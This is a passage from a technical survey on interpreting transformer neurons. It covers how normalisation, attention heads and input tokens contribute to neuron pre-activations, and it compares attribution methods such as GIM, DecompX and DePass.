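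The final normalisation can stay when splitting pre-activations, because neurons don't read its output. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, recommend keeping it for a different reason: without it, a model can lower its training loss by making the final residual stream vector longer, which inflates its confidence. They phased out the internal normalisation while training small models of 1 to 30 million parameters from scratch, and the loss ended up about 0.7% to 1.5% higher than normal.

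None of this work goes beyond the scale of GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). A LayerNorm-free model also differs from the original. In GPT-2 Medium, removing LayerNorm shrank the huge residual stream vector at the first position to a length of 300 to 500, and the share of heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token fell from 55% to 45%. Contributions computed in a LayerNorm-free model are exact for that model but only indirect evidence about the original.

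### Self-repair through normalisation

The hydra effect is also called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda expected later heads and MLP layers to cause nearly all of it, and were the first to show that normalisation causes some of it. Removing a component that points the same way as the rest of the stream shrinks the scale, so normalisation amplifies everything that remains.

Because of Pythia's parallel layout, only the final normalisation comes after a last-layer head, so any repair must come from the scale. Rushing and Nanda took one such head in the 160-million-parameter model and looked at the 2% of tokens where it had the largest direct effect. The scale shrank on all of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with zero, on 99% when they used its average, and on 91% when they used its output from an unrelated text. For another last-layer head, replacing the output with zero sometimes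 raised the correct token's score even though the head had been pushing that score up. The same reversal occurred with the embedding in the worked example.

Across several models, they estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. The figure is rough because it covers only each head's top 2% of tokens and clips every value to between 0 and 100%. They present it more as a sign that the mechanism exists than as a measurement. They advise researchers either to avoid replacing outputs with zero or to freeze LayerNorm during the experiment.

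Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, apply the freeze to gradients. They describe normalisation as zero-sum, because a component that grows shrinks the influence of all the others. Ordinary gradients include this effect, so they understate the importance of some components. Their method, GIM, divides by the stored scale on the backward pass instead of differentiating through it, and adds one correction for attention and another for multiplication. GIM had the highest average score on one of the two main measures of a public benchmark for finding the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour.

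GIM was tested with and without freezing the normalisation scale, by scoring input tokens, replacing the highest-scoring ones and measuring how much the output changed. Without the freeze, its result on a set of yes/no questions fell from 0.69 to 0.36 in Llama 3.2 1B. In Qwen2.5 3B, the result was higher without the freeze on five of six datasets. But when the lowest-scoring tokens were replaced instead, the freeze gave better results on five of the six. Adding only the freeze to a standard gradient method raised the result for Llama 3.2 1B from 0.18 to 0.50 on the yes/no questions, but lowered it for Qwen2.5 3B from 0.53 to 0.18 on hate-speech detection.

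Freezing the scale therefore seems to help mostly in combination with other corrections. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) provide another example in *RelP*, where they freeze the scale together with attention patterns and parts of other nonlinear steps. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, their estimates correlated at 0.956 with the measured effects of replacing those outputs, compared with 0.006 for ordinary gradients. Freezing the scale can't account for all of the improvement, because removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 altogether did not make gradient estimates more accurate.

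Freezing the scale is best justified when a researcher wants to know what contributed to a pre-activation, or what would happen if many components were removed at once. It gives the wrong answer when the researcher wants to know the effect of removing one component and keeping the rest, because the compensation is part of that effect.

### When the scale is the mechanism

Some neurons work mainly by changing the normalisation scale, and an analysis that holds the scale fixed would miss them almost completely. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies a small group in the last MLP layer called entropy neurons. Their write vectors are unusually long, which suggests that the neurons matter, yet they barely favour any token over another.

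In GPT-2 Small, this happens because the matrix that turns the final stream into output scores gives almost no weight to about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these dimensions, which makes the stream vector longer. The final LayerNorm then divides by a larger number, so the differences between the scores shrink. The model usually still predicts the same token, but with less confidence.

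Stolfo and colleagues tested this by setting a neuron's activation to its average, once with the scale recomputed and once with it frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the effect on the model's loss was about the same in both cases. For six entropy neurons, the effect was much smaller with the scale frozen, in some cases a small fraction of the full effect. One of these neurons is especially important in repeated text, where GPT-2 Small's predictions become very confident. Holding its activation down to its earlier average cut the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, by up to 70%. The neuron hedges the model's predictions, raising the loss a little when a confident prediction is right and lowering it a lot when the prediction is wrong.

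The LayerNorm-free models support this account. Three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium affected the loss in the original model but had no effect after LayerNorm was removed. The model also became overconfident, though probably not only because these neurons stopped having an effect. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) identifies some in Llama 3 8B, where they have shorter write vectors than other neurons. A search for long write vectors would therefore miss them.

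No other neuron reads the output of the last MLP layer, so these neurons never appear in the split of a pre-activation. The same mechanism could also work earlier in the model. Neuron N in the worked example is a small case, since it contributes nothing to the target neuron but still lowers its pre-activation by 0.07. Stolfo and colleagues did not look for larger cases because they chose the last layer to avoid other effects that would complicate the analysis. A researcher can check for them by listing each component's share of the squared scale next to its contribution. If a component has a large share and a small contribution, measuring its effect on the neuron requires recomputing the scale.

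## Contributions from attention heads

An attention head that writes the vector h contributes (ŵ · h) / s to a neuron, like any other component, but h has an inner structure because the head averages over positions. Let αⱼ be the head's attention weight on position j, and let uⱼ be what the head would contribute if it put all of its attention there. Then

head's contribution = Σ αⱼ uⱼ

In the worked example, head A contributed 1 from position 1 and 0.5 from position 2. If it attended equally to both, u₁ is 2 and u₂ is 1, and its total contribution is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If the attention weights had been 0.9 and 0.1, with the same vectors and the scale frozen, the head would have contributed 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9.

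According to *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, moving a fraction of the attention between positions changes the contribution by at most that fraction times the gap between the largest and smallest uⱼ. In the example, this limit is 0.4 × 1, which equals the change from 1.5 to 1.9. The limit matters because the paper uses approximate attention patterns, which it treats as safe if moving 5% of the attention could not drastically change the neuron's output.

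An attention weight on its own is weak evidence that a position matters to a neuron, since the information the head moves from there may not affect the neuron. According to *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that attention weights correlate poorly with the importance of the inputs, and others replied that the weights can still be informative under some conditions. A contribution is a better measure because it combines the weight with what the head delivers to the neuron.

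### Heads that drive next-token neurons

Neo and colleagues, who found the "number" neuron described earlier, made an early systematic study of which heads drive which neurons. They studied what they call next-token neurons, which they found by scoring each neuron by the largest dot product between its write vector and any token's embedding. In GPT-2 Large, the highest-scoring neuron for a token was usually in a late layer, so they took the top 40 neurons from each of the last five layers. In GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and two Pythia models, they took the top 20 from each of the last three or four layers.

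The 10,000 prompts came from the Pile, a public collection of text that includes books, code and academic papers. After choosing a neuron's top 20 prompts, the researchers cut words from the start of each one as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of its activation. This reduced a news article about a baseball stadium to "while baseball stadiums can come and", where the next word is "go". They discarded prompts that were still longer than 100 tokens.

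A head counted as active on a prompt if it passed the threshold of two standard deviations. For each head that was active on between 25% and 75% of a neuron's prompts, GPT-4 was given the active and inactive prompts and asked what set them apart. Each explanation was scored by GPT-4's predictions on 10 new prompts that strongly activated the neuron.

Some of the explanations are convincing. One head in GPT-2 Large drives the "as" neuron in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". In GPT-2 Medium, two heads drive the same "day" neuron, one in hopeful phrases like "it may one day" and the other in "modern-day" and "present-day". A head in GPT-2 Small drives a "then" neuron in shell scripts.

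The average scores are much less impressive:

| Model | Neurons | Mean explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Next-token | 0.650 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Next-token | 0.610 |
| GPT-2 Large | Next-token | 0.575 |
| GPT-2 Large | Random, last five layers | 0.558 |
| Pythia 160M | Next-token | 0.621 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Next-token | 0.574 |

The difference between next-token and random neurons in GPT-2 Large is statistically significant but only 0.017. Heads may drive ordinary late neurons in recognisable contexts nearly as often as they drive next-token neurons, or the explanations may be poor for both groups. The other models score higher but have no random-neuron baseline, so it is unclear how much of their scores is specific to next-token neurons.

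The score is also noisy, because each head has only 10 test prompts and one prediction can shift the score a lot. Neo and colleagues describe it as the average of the true positive and true negative rates, but the formula they print divides by the number of prompts GPT-4 put in each class, so it instead measures how often GPT-4's "active" and "inactive" predictions were right.

Some of the low scores reflect GPT-4's limits. One group of heads was active only when a phrase had occurred earlier in the prompt and was about to occur again. Each prompt repeated a different phrase, and GPT-4 missed the pattern, writing explanations that were too general or that pointed to the length of the prompts. A stronger language model might find more of these patterns.

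### Which heads count as active

The study's head score leaves out the normalisation scale. This does not affect which heads pass the threshold, because the scale would shrink the mean and standard deviation along with the scores. The gain could matter more. The paper never mentions LayerNorm, so it is unclear whether the gain was folded into the read vectors. If it was not, the scores overweight some dimensions of the stream and underweight others, and folding in the gain might change which heads pass the threshold.

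The threshold is relative, so a head can count as active without contributing much. A neuron in layer 31 (counting from 0) receives input from 640 heads. If their scores followed a bell curve, about 15 would pass on every prompt, even if all the contributions were tiny. The threshold also excludes heads with large negative contributions, so a head that normally lowers a neuron's pre-activation but stops doing so in one context would never appear in the results.

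Keeping only heads that are active on 25% to 75% of the prompts works as a rough baseline, since it removes heads that contribute the same large amount everywhere. But it also removes any head that drives the neuron on all of the neuron's top prompts, and such a head could be the main reason the neuron fires.

The formula also includes heads in the neuron's own layer, which, as noted earlier, is wrong for Pythia. Neo and colleagues do not discuss Pythia's parallel layout or link to any code, so they may have excluded these heads in practice or missed the issue. They number heads with a single index. If that index runs layer by layer, the heads in all eight published Pythia examples are at least three layers before the neuron, so none pairs a neuron with a head in its own layer. The average scores could still include pairs in which the head cannot affect the neuron. For the 160-million-parameter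 model, 12 of the 120 to 144 heads that the formula includes are in the neuron's own layer. Including them also changes the mean and standard deviation, and therefore the threshold for every other head.

### What the ablations measured

Neo and colleagues checked that the active heads mattered by setting one head's output to zero at a time and measuring the probability of the neuron's token. If the explanations fully captured what the heads did, the probability should have fallen only on prompts where the head was active. It fell more on those prompts than on others, and the difference was statistically significant in all three GPT-2 models, with p-values from about 10⁻⁵ in GPT-2 Small to 10⁻²³ in GPT-2 Large. The changes were small compared with the original probabilities, which the researchers attribute to self-repair or to other heads that respond to the same contexts. They report no ablations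 for Pythia.

This supports the claim that the heads help to predict the token, but not that they do so through the neuron. A head's output also goes to many other neurons and directly to the end of the model. A head that writes a vector close to the embedding of "number" will raise that token's score in GPT-2 even if the "number" neuron never fires. A more direct test would use the same ablation runs to record the neuron's pre-activation with and without the head, then compare the change with the head's contribution.

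In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2023) looked for the MLP neurons that most raised the probability of a correct answer in GPT-2 Large and Llama-7B. They then used dot products with those neurons' read vectors to rank the layers that activated them. In both models, an attention layer ranked first when the answer was a capital city or a country, and an MLP layer ranked first when it was a colour or a number. This suggests that the balance between heads and earlier neurons depends on the kind of fact. But the ablations measured only the models' answers, so they do not confirm that the top-ranked layers activate those neurons.

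Yu and Ananiadou (2024) made the missing measurement in a later paper, *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*. They disabled each of Llama-7B's 1,024 heads in turn and tested the model on 1,600 prompts with two-digit sums. Most heads made little difference, but disabling one head in layer 17 cut accuracy from 74.8% to 53.4%. With that head disabled, the activation of a layer-28 neuron that promotes "8" and "eight" fell from 6.21 to 0.95 on the prompt "3+5=". Across all one-digit additions and subtractions, disabling it reduced the activations of the ten most important neurons by 77.1%.

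These figures are much larger than the changes in token probability in the GPT-2 study, partly because Yu and Ananiadou chose the neurons whose importance to the answer fell most when they disabled the head. That choice made a large drop in activation likely. The drop is also a total effect, so it includes any influence the head has through other neurons. Neurons in layers 19 and 25 also lost most of their activation, and their write vectors line up with the read vector of the layer-28 neuron, so the head probably affects that neuron partly through them. Yu and Ananiadou do not calculate the head's direct contribution to the layer-28 neuron, which could be well below the 5.26 drop in that neuron's activation.

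### What a frozen attention pattern leaves out

The model calculates the attention weights αⱼ, which we have so far taken as given, from the stream. At the current position, the head multiplies the normalised stream by a learned matrix to get a vector called the query. At each position it can attend to, it multiplies the normalised stream by another matrix to get a key. Each position's attention score is the dot product of its key with the query, divided by a constant. The softmax function turns the scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

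Head A's two positions had equal weights, so their scores were equal. Raising the score of position 1 by about 2.2 would change the weights to 0.9 and 0.1, and the contribution from 1.5 to 1.9. Suppose an earlier neuron had caused this by writing something to position 1 that affected only the key. Freezing the attention pattern would still give the right contribution for head A, 1.9, but would attribute none of it to the earlier neuron, because the calculation leaves out what determined the attention weights.

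Methods that trace computation across a whole model usually treat attention weights as constants and don't explain them. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies such a method to the image generator FLUX.1, using stored attention weights. It calls explaining these weights "a separate, harder problem" and notes that earlier work on language models has the same restriction.

Freezing attention can leave out the most interesting part of an explanation, which is why the model attended to one word and not another. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". With frozen attention, the earlier "Sally" gets most of the credit. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this is not useful, because it amounts to the model producing "Sally" after attending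 to "Sally".

Evidence is mixed on how much attention patterns change when a component is removed. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) finds similar results from disabling heads whether later attention patterns are allowed to change or held at their original values. But when Kamath and colleagues interfered with the attention of the heads that carry "Sally", they had to change 3% to 10% of the model's heads to alter the prediction. When they froze the other heads' patterns, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts to, which is self-repair through attention. If so, freezing the patterns could make a head look more necessary than it is.

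### Splitting the attention score

An attention score is a product of two vectors that both come from the stream, so it can be split too. Write x for the normalised stream at the current position, y for the normalised stream at the position the head attends to, and W for the combined query and key matrices. The score is then x · Wy, up to a constant. If x is a sum of parts xᵢ and y is a sum of parts yⱼ, multiplying out gives

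score = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ · Wyⱼ

Each term comes from a pair of parts, one from each position, and the terms add up exactly to the score. The parts could be the outputs of heads and neurons, as in the decomposition of a pre-activation. But a head in the last layer of GPT-2 Small reads about 34,000 components at each position, so there would be more than a billion pairs.

Kamath and colleagues keep the list manageable by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the stream as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each vector is a feature, ideally active only when the text has some recognisable property, such as containing the name of an aunt or uncle. Only a small share of the features are active at any position, so the researchers can sort the pairs by size and read the largest. The sum also includes terms for a constant and for the autoencoder's reconstruction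 error. In models with rotary embeddings, W also depends on the positions.

They also record how much of the connection between two features each head carries. This "head loading" is the attention weight multiplied by what the head would deliver from one feature to the other. It has the same form as αⱼuⱼ, with features in place of the stream and the neuron. The loadings show which heads' attention needs explaining.

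In one example, Haiku answers "Yes" to the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" if "yellow" is replaced with "red". The researchers first traced the answers back with frozen attention. The "Yes" depended on a feature for plausible properties of things, and the "No" on a feature for statements that don't fit together. Both features got strong input from the word "banana". The input features differed somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the different answers.

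The prompts differed in which heads carried the input. What the researchers call concordance heads carried it in the yellow prompt, and discordance heads carried it in the red one. Splitting the attention scores showed why. The pair of "yellow" at the current position and "banana" at the earlier one raised the score in the concordance heads and lowered it in the discordance heads. The pair of "red" and "banana" had the opposite effects.

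The researchers tested this by changing only the inputs to these heads' queries. Reducing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one moved the concordance heads' attention away from "banana" and the discordance heads' attention towards it, and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The example is strong evidence that the pairs can be used to identify what controls a head's attention, at least on a prompt chosen for study.

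A head's top feature pairs can be correct for each example without revealing the rule the head follows. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic paper, studied a head in the same model that connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". As expected, the top pairs matched a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the three digits after it. These pairs would suggest that the head does this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

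Another head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", which had no apparent connection to it. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written a Zambian feature at the position of "a". The top pair consisted of that feature and an Ivory Coast feature. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

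A more basic limit of splitting a score is that the attention weight on a position also depends on the scores of all the other positions. In the worked example, lowering position 2's score by 2.2 would change the weights to 0.9 and 0.1, just as raising position 1's score would, but the cause would not appear in any pair at position 1. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the pairs at every position, including those that lower a score, but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. Luger and colleagues still list this competition between positions as something their method cannot capture.

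Gradients do take the competition into account. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) differentiates through the softmax to give credit to what shaped the queries and keys. Applied to a neuron, with c for the head's contribution, its formula gives the effect of slightly raising the score of position j as

αⱼ (uⱼ − c)

Attending more to a position increases the head's contribution only if that position contributes more per unit of attention than the head's current average. For head A, the effect is 0.25 per unit of score at position 1 and −0.25 at position 2. At the first rate, raising the score at position 1 by 2.2 would add 0.55 to the contribution, but the actual increase is 0.4 because the effect shrinks as the weights become more uneven. The contributions with frozen attention already add up to the full pre-activation, so adding these effects as credit for queries and keys would count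 some of it twice.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains existing models further so that they attend to fewer positions, which leaves less attention to explain. On a prompt that asks for the opposite of "large", five connections between positions carried 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the answer "small". Features for "opposite" and "large" drove the keys, in line with what Kamath and colleagues found for a similar prompt in French. The results describe the retrained model and, as with models that have no LayerNorm, may not hold for the original.

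### Learned features as targets

Learned features can also take the neuron's place as the thing being explained. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on the output of attention layers, including all 12 in GPT-2 Small. For each head, the autoencoder takes the weighted average that the head computes before the final output matrix, and it joins these vectors end to end. A feature has a read vector and a ReLU, much like a neuron. If zᵢ is head i's vector and wᵢ is the part of the feature's read vector that lines up with it, then, leaving out biases,

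feature's pre-activation = w₁ · z₁ + w₂ · z₂ + … + w₁₂ · z₁₂

Kissane and colleagues call each term a direct feature attribution. With frozen attention patterns, they also split the terms by source position.

This split avoids two of the problems with neurons. There is no normalisation between the heads and the feature, so no scale has to be frozen. Heads in the same layer also do not take each other's output as input, so removing one leaves the others unchanged. A head's term is therefore exactly how much the feature's pre-activation would fall without that head, which is not generally true of a neuron's term.

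The disadvantage is that the model never computes these features. Replacing a layer's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 76% to 99% of the layer's benefit to GPT-2 Small's predictions, depending on the layer. The split is exact for the feature, but the feature captures only part of the heads' output.

A second measure uses only the autoencoder's weights, not any input text. Each feature also has an output vector, which the autoencoder uses to rebuild the heads' outputs, and this vector divides into one slice per head. The length of a head's slice, as a share of the total, estimates how strongly the head writes the feature. This measure describes a head in general, while the direct attribution describes a single passage.

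Kissane and colleagues used the second measure to inspect the ten features most strongly associated with each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs. They checked one head in the second-to-last layer without using the autoencoder. It affected the model's loss more than any other head in its layer, both when the model copied digits and when it completed web addresses. GPT-4's explanations in the next-token study are therefore best read as describing when a head drives one particular neuron, and the head may do something unrelated elsewhere.

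Features can also distinguish heads that seem to do the same job. Two heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small (counting from 0) are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and attend to the token that followed it. The features of one head suggested that it works only when at least two tokens match, as in "ABC … AB", where it would attend to C. Kissane and colleagues tested this on real text by changing the earlier of the two matching tokens so that only one still matched. That head's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other head's was still 0.43.

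## Contributions from tokens

Knowing which head drives a neuron leaves open which words the head drew on. A head's contribution is Σ αⱼuⱼ, where uⱼ is what the head would contribute if it put all of its attention on position j. Written out, and leaving aside biases,

uⱼ = (ŵ · M yⱼ) / s

Here yⱼ is the normalised stream at position j, and M is the product of the head's value and output matrices, which turns what the head reads at a position into what it writes. Position j therefore contributes αⱼ(ŵ · M yⱼ) / s through this head, and we sum these amounts over all the heads that read position j.

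Both ŵ and M are fixed, so one can multiply them before running any text. The product works as an extra read vector, which shows what the neuron responds to at other positions through that head. A first-layer neuron in GPT-2 Small has 12 of these vectors, one per head, so the same word can raise its pre-activation through one head and lower it through another.

### Source positions and input tokens

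In the first layer, yⱼ depends only on the token at position j and, in GPT-2, on the position itself, so a contribution from position j is a contribution from the token there. By the second layer, first-layer heads have copied information from earlier tokens into the stream at position j, so any head that reads this position also reads that information.

Suppose a second-layer head contributes 1.5 to a neuron's pre-activation, with 1 coming from position 1 and 0.5 from position 2. Suppose also that a first-layer head had already copied part of token 1 into position 2, and that 0.3 of the 0.5 comes from this copy.

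| Partition | First | Second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By source position | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| By input token | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

Position 2 accounts for a third of the contribution (upper row), but the word typed there accounts for only 13% (lower row). Both figures are correct, but it is easy to compute a position's share and mistakenly report it as the word's, because software usually labels each position with its word.

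In *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, Oh and Schuler (2023) found signs of this mixing in Meta's 125-million-parameter OPT model. They scored each word in a text by how much its share of the final stream raised the probability of the next word, then compared the scores with each layer's average attention weights. The correlation was weak in every layer but strongest in the first. They attribute the weaker correlation in later layers to heads attending to vectors that already mix several tokens.

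### A token formula for GPT-2 Small's first layer

A token's contribution to a neuron varies with context, even in the first layer. Its attention weight depends on its position, on the current token and, through the softmax, on every other token the head can attend to. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Alex Gibson removes most of this dependence for six of the 12 heads, which leaves a table with one number for each pair of vocabulary token and neuron.

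The derivation starts from the first-layer keys, which GPT-2 builds from the sum of the token and position embeddings, divided by the length of that sum. Because of the division, each embedding's contribution to the key depends on the other embedding. Gibson replaces the key with two separate terms. The first is the key the token would have at the current position. The second corrects for the token's actual position, using a typical length in place of the true one. This works because the token and position embeddings are nearly at right angles (cosine similarity below 0.15) and the position embedding's length changes slowly along the text. The approximation is best for nearby tokens, where most first-layer heads put most of their attention.

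Because the softmax is exponential, a sum in the score becomes a product in the weight:

αᵢ = posᵢ × content(xᵢ) / D

The positional kernel, posᵢ, is the attention that position i would receive if all the tokens were identical. The factor content(xᵢ) measures how strongly the head favours the token at position i. The denominator D is the sum of posⱼ × content(xⱼ) over all positions, which makes the weights add up to one. Gibson found that these approximate patterns typically differed from the true ones by about 5% of the attention on 100 web texts.

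The other tokens now affect αᵢ only through D, the kernel-weighted average of their content factors. When the kernel covers many positions, this average stays close to its expected value. For example, with a kernel spread evenly over 200 independently drawn tokens, the standard deviation of D would be about 7% of that of a single token's content factor.

Some first-layer heads have local kernels, some have uniform kernels, and some have kernels that decay slowly with distance. Gibson uses six heads of the last type. Across 1,000 web texts, their denominators stayed moderately close to a common value. The denominators of three heads varied more because those heads emphasise stop words, such as "the" and "of", whose frequency varies between texts. Program code produced outliers in two of them.

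Gibson therefore takes each head's D from a single calibration text with an average share of stop words and treats it as a constant. There are two more simplifications: all six heads get the same median kernel, and the normalisation scale s depends only on the current token and position. A token t then has the following contribution to a neuron:

contribution(t) = Σ content(t) × (ŵ · M yₜ) / (s × D)

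The sum runs over the six heads, each with its own content factor, M and D, and yₜ is the normalised embedding of t at the current position. Together, the six heads supply

Σᵢ posᵢ × contribution(xᵢ)

to the neuron's pre-activation. Gibson fixes the current token as "the" and places it halfway through the longest text the model accepts.

According to this formula, the neuron adds up evidence word by word, and word order matters only because nearer words count for more. A single word has little effect. If the kernel gave each of the last 100 positions a weight of 0.01, a word with a contribution of 5 would add only 0.05 to the pre-activation, so it would take many such words to make the neuron fire.

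To find neurons that depend on the surrounding text, Gibson keeps each neuron whose 20th largest word contribution exceeds 5. The threshold was low enough to keep at least 100 of the 3,072 first-layer neurons. Most of them respond to a recognisable topic or style, such as astronomy, legal language or role-playing games. The language model DeepSeek-R1 labelled each neuron from its top 50 words. It was also instructed to drop neurons that seemed offensive or whose top words were mostly odd fragments, so the published catalogue is tidier than the full set.

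Neuron 704 distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Its most positive contributions come from words such as "favour", "centre", "whilst" and "BBC", and its most negative from "color", "center", "gotten" and "Texas". The fragment "recogn" also ranks near the top, probably because GPT-2's vocabulary has a single token for "recognize" but splits "recognise" into pieces. The negative contributions are as informative as the positive ones, and a list of the passages that activate the neuron most would not show them. The neuron did not fire on the calibration text, so its role has to be inferred from the weights.

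### How accurate the token formula is

Gibson tested the formula on 1,000 random web texts by replacing the current token with "the", running the model, and taking the dot product of the six heads' combined output with the neuron's input weights. For the median neuron, predicted and true values had a correlation of 0.95, and the formula left 14% of the variance unexplained. With the best shift and rescaling of the predictions, a correlation of 0.95 would leave only about 10% unexplained, so part of the error is probably systematic. Gibson reports a small systematic bias in some neurons but does not explain it. For a neuron that responds to religious text, the formula's predictions were consistently too low on the Bible, which has an unusual share of stop words.

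These figures cover only the six heads' part of the pre-activation. The rest comes from the other six heads, the current token's embedding and the biases. Gibson does not measure how often the formula correctly predicts that a neuron fires. A current token other than "the" would also change the queries, and so every number in the table. The formula is therefore better evidence of which contexts a neuron favours than of whether it will fire at a particular word.

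Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, split the attention scores in the same layer exactly, using the true normalisation scales. This gives one term for the two tokens, one for the two positions, two that pair a token with a position, and two that depend only on the token or position the head attends to. The term for the two tokens identifies heads that join pieces of words and names. When the current token is "tarian", "Liber" has the highest score of any earlier token in head 4. For "Jackson", the tokens "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" score highly in head 7.

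Heads 7 and 11, which did best at picking out such combinations, are not among Gibson's six, so Gibson's table omits some of the first layer's most specific information about neighbouring words. Kamoda and colleagues' method explains the scores exactly but not the attention weights, and they do not extend the analysis to neurons.

Gibson's method also depends on how a model represents position. It works for models that add position embeddings to the residual stream, and more easily for those that add a fixed bias to the attention scores. With rotary embeddings, a head may give one token a higher score than another at some positions and a lower score at others, so a token may have no single content factor.

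### Carrying token shares through later layers

One can compute each input token's contribution to a neuron in a later layer by working either backwards from the neuron or forwards from the embeddings. The forward approach keeps a separate vector at each position for each input token. At the start, the only non-zero vector at position 5 is the embedding of token 5. Each attention layer then uses its stored attention pattern to move every token's vectors between positions, and each normalisation divides them by its stored scale. Both steps are linear because the patterns and scales are fixed, so the vectors at each position still add up to the residual stream there.

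The outputs of MLP layers are harder to attribute to tokens. A neuron's activation is a nonlinear function of the total contribution from all the tokens, so there is no unique way to divide it among them.

Early methods left this step out. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) studied BERT, a model that reads a whole text at once to classify it. It measured the length of the vector that each position passes to every other in a layer, including the effects of the residual connections and both normalisations. It then combined the layers with rollout, a 2020 technique that multiplies their score tables together. On a sentiment task, the resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.77 with gradient-based scores, compared with −0.11 for rollout with plain attention weights. This shows agreement with another attribution method, which could itself be wrong.

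Lengths are also unsuitable for explaining a neuron because they cannot be negative, so they do not show whether a token's contribution points along the neuron's read vector or against it. *DecompX*, by some of the same researchers, therefore keeps the vectors themselves. It also includes the MLP layers by multiplying each token's share of a neuron's pre-activation by the ratio of the activation to the pre-activation.

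Oh and Schuler published another exact method in the same year. They use the slope of the nonlinearity at the neuron's actual pre-activation and collect the remainder in a separate bias term. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a third rule, applying a softmax to the tokens' scores for the neuron so that each token gets a positive fraction of the activation.

The three rules can give quite different answers. Take a GELU neuron whose pre-activation of 1.5 consists of 1.3 from token 1, 0.7 from token 2 and a bias of −0.5. Its activation is about 1.40:

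| Rule | Token 1 | Token 2 | Bias term | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio (*DecompX*, before it distributes the bias) | 1.21 | 0.65 | −0.47 | 1.40 |
| Slope (Oh and Schuler) | 1.47 | 0.79 | −0.86 | 1.40 |
| Softmax (Hong and colleagues) | 0.90 | 0.50 | none | 1.40 |

(The first row differs from the total by 0.01 because of rounding.) Each rule accounts for the whole activation, but the amount credited to each token depends on the rule, and the differences carry over into every later layer that uses the neuron's output.

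### How DePass works

DePass, short for "decomposed forward pass", first runs the model normally and stores the attention patterns, normalisation scales and activations. It then runs the text through the model again in separate parts:

1. It assigns each embedding to its own token and gives all the other tokens a vector of zeros at that position.
2. In each attention layer, it passes every token's vectors through the heads with the stored patterns and scales, and adds the results to that token's vectors.
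3. In each MLP layer, it takes the dot product of every token's vector with a neuron's read vector, turns these scores into fractions with a softmax, and gives each token its fraction of the neuron's stored output.
4. After the last layer, it takes the dot product of each token's vector with whatever the researcher wants to explain, such as the score of a predicted word.

One can also stop at any layer and use a neuron's folded read vector in step 4. Dividing by the stored scale then gives each input token's contribution to the neuron's pre-activation. Hong and colleagues do not test this use, but it needs no new techniques.

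The method keeps a vector for every pair of position and token. For a text of 1,000 tokens in Llama-2-7B, whose stream has 4,096 dimensions, this takes about 8 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Researchers can save memory by grouping tokens or processing them in batches. The method can also track parts other than tokens. Hong and colleagues used it to score all 11,008 neurons in one of Llama-2-7B's MLP layers for their influence on an output. This took 7 seconds, compared with 321 seconds for removing the neurons one at a time.

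### What the softmax does to the shares

The softmax in step 3 is the least principled part of DePass, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that it is a heuristic. It gives every token a positive fraction of the activation, including tokens that lowered the neuron's pre-activation. If one token contributes 3 and 100 others contribute nothing, the first gets about 17% of the activation and the others share the remaining 83%. Implementations also have to exclude tokens that come later in the text. Their zero vectors have a score of 0, and e⁰ is 1, so the formula as written would give them a positive fraction too.

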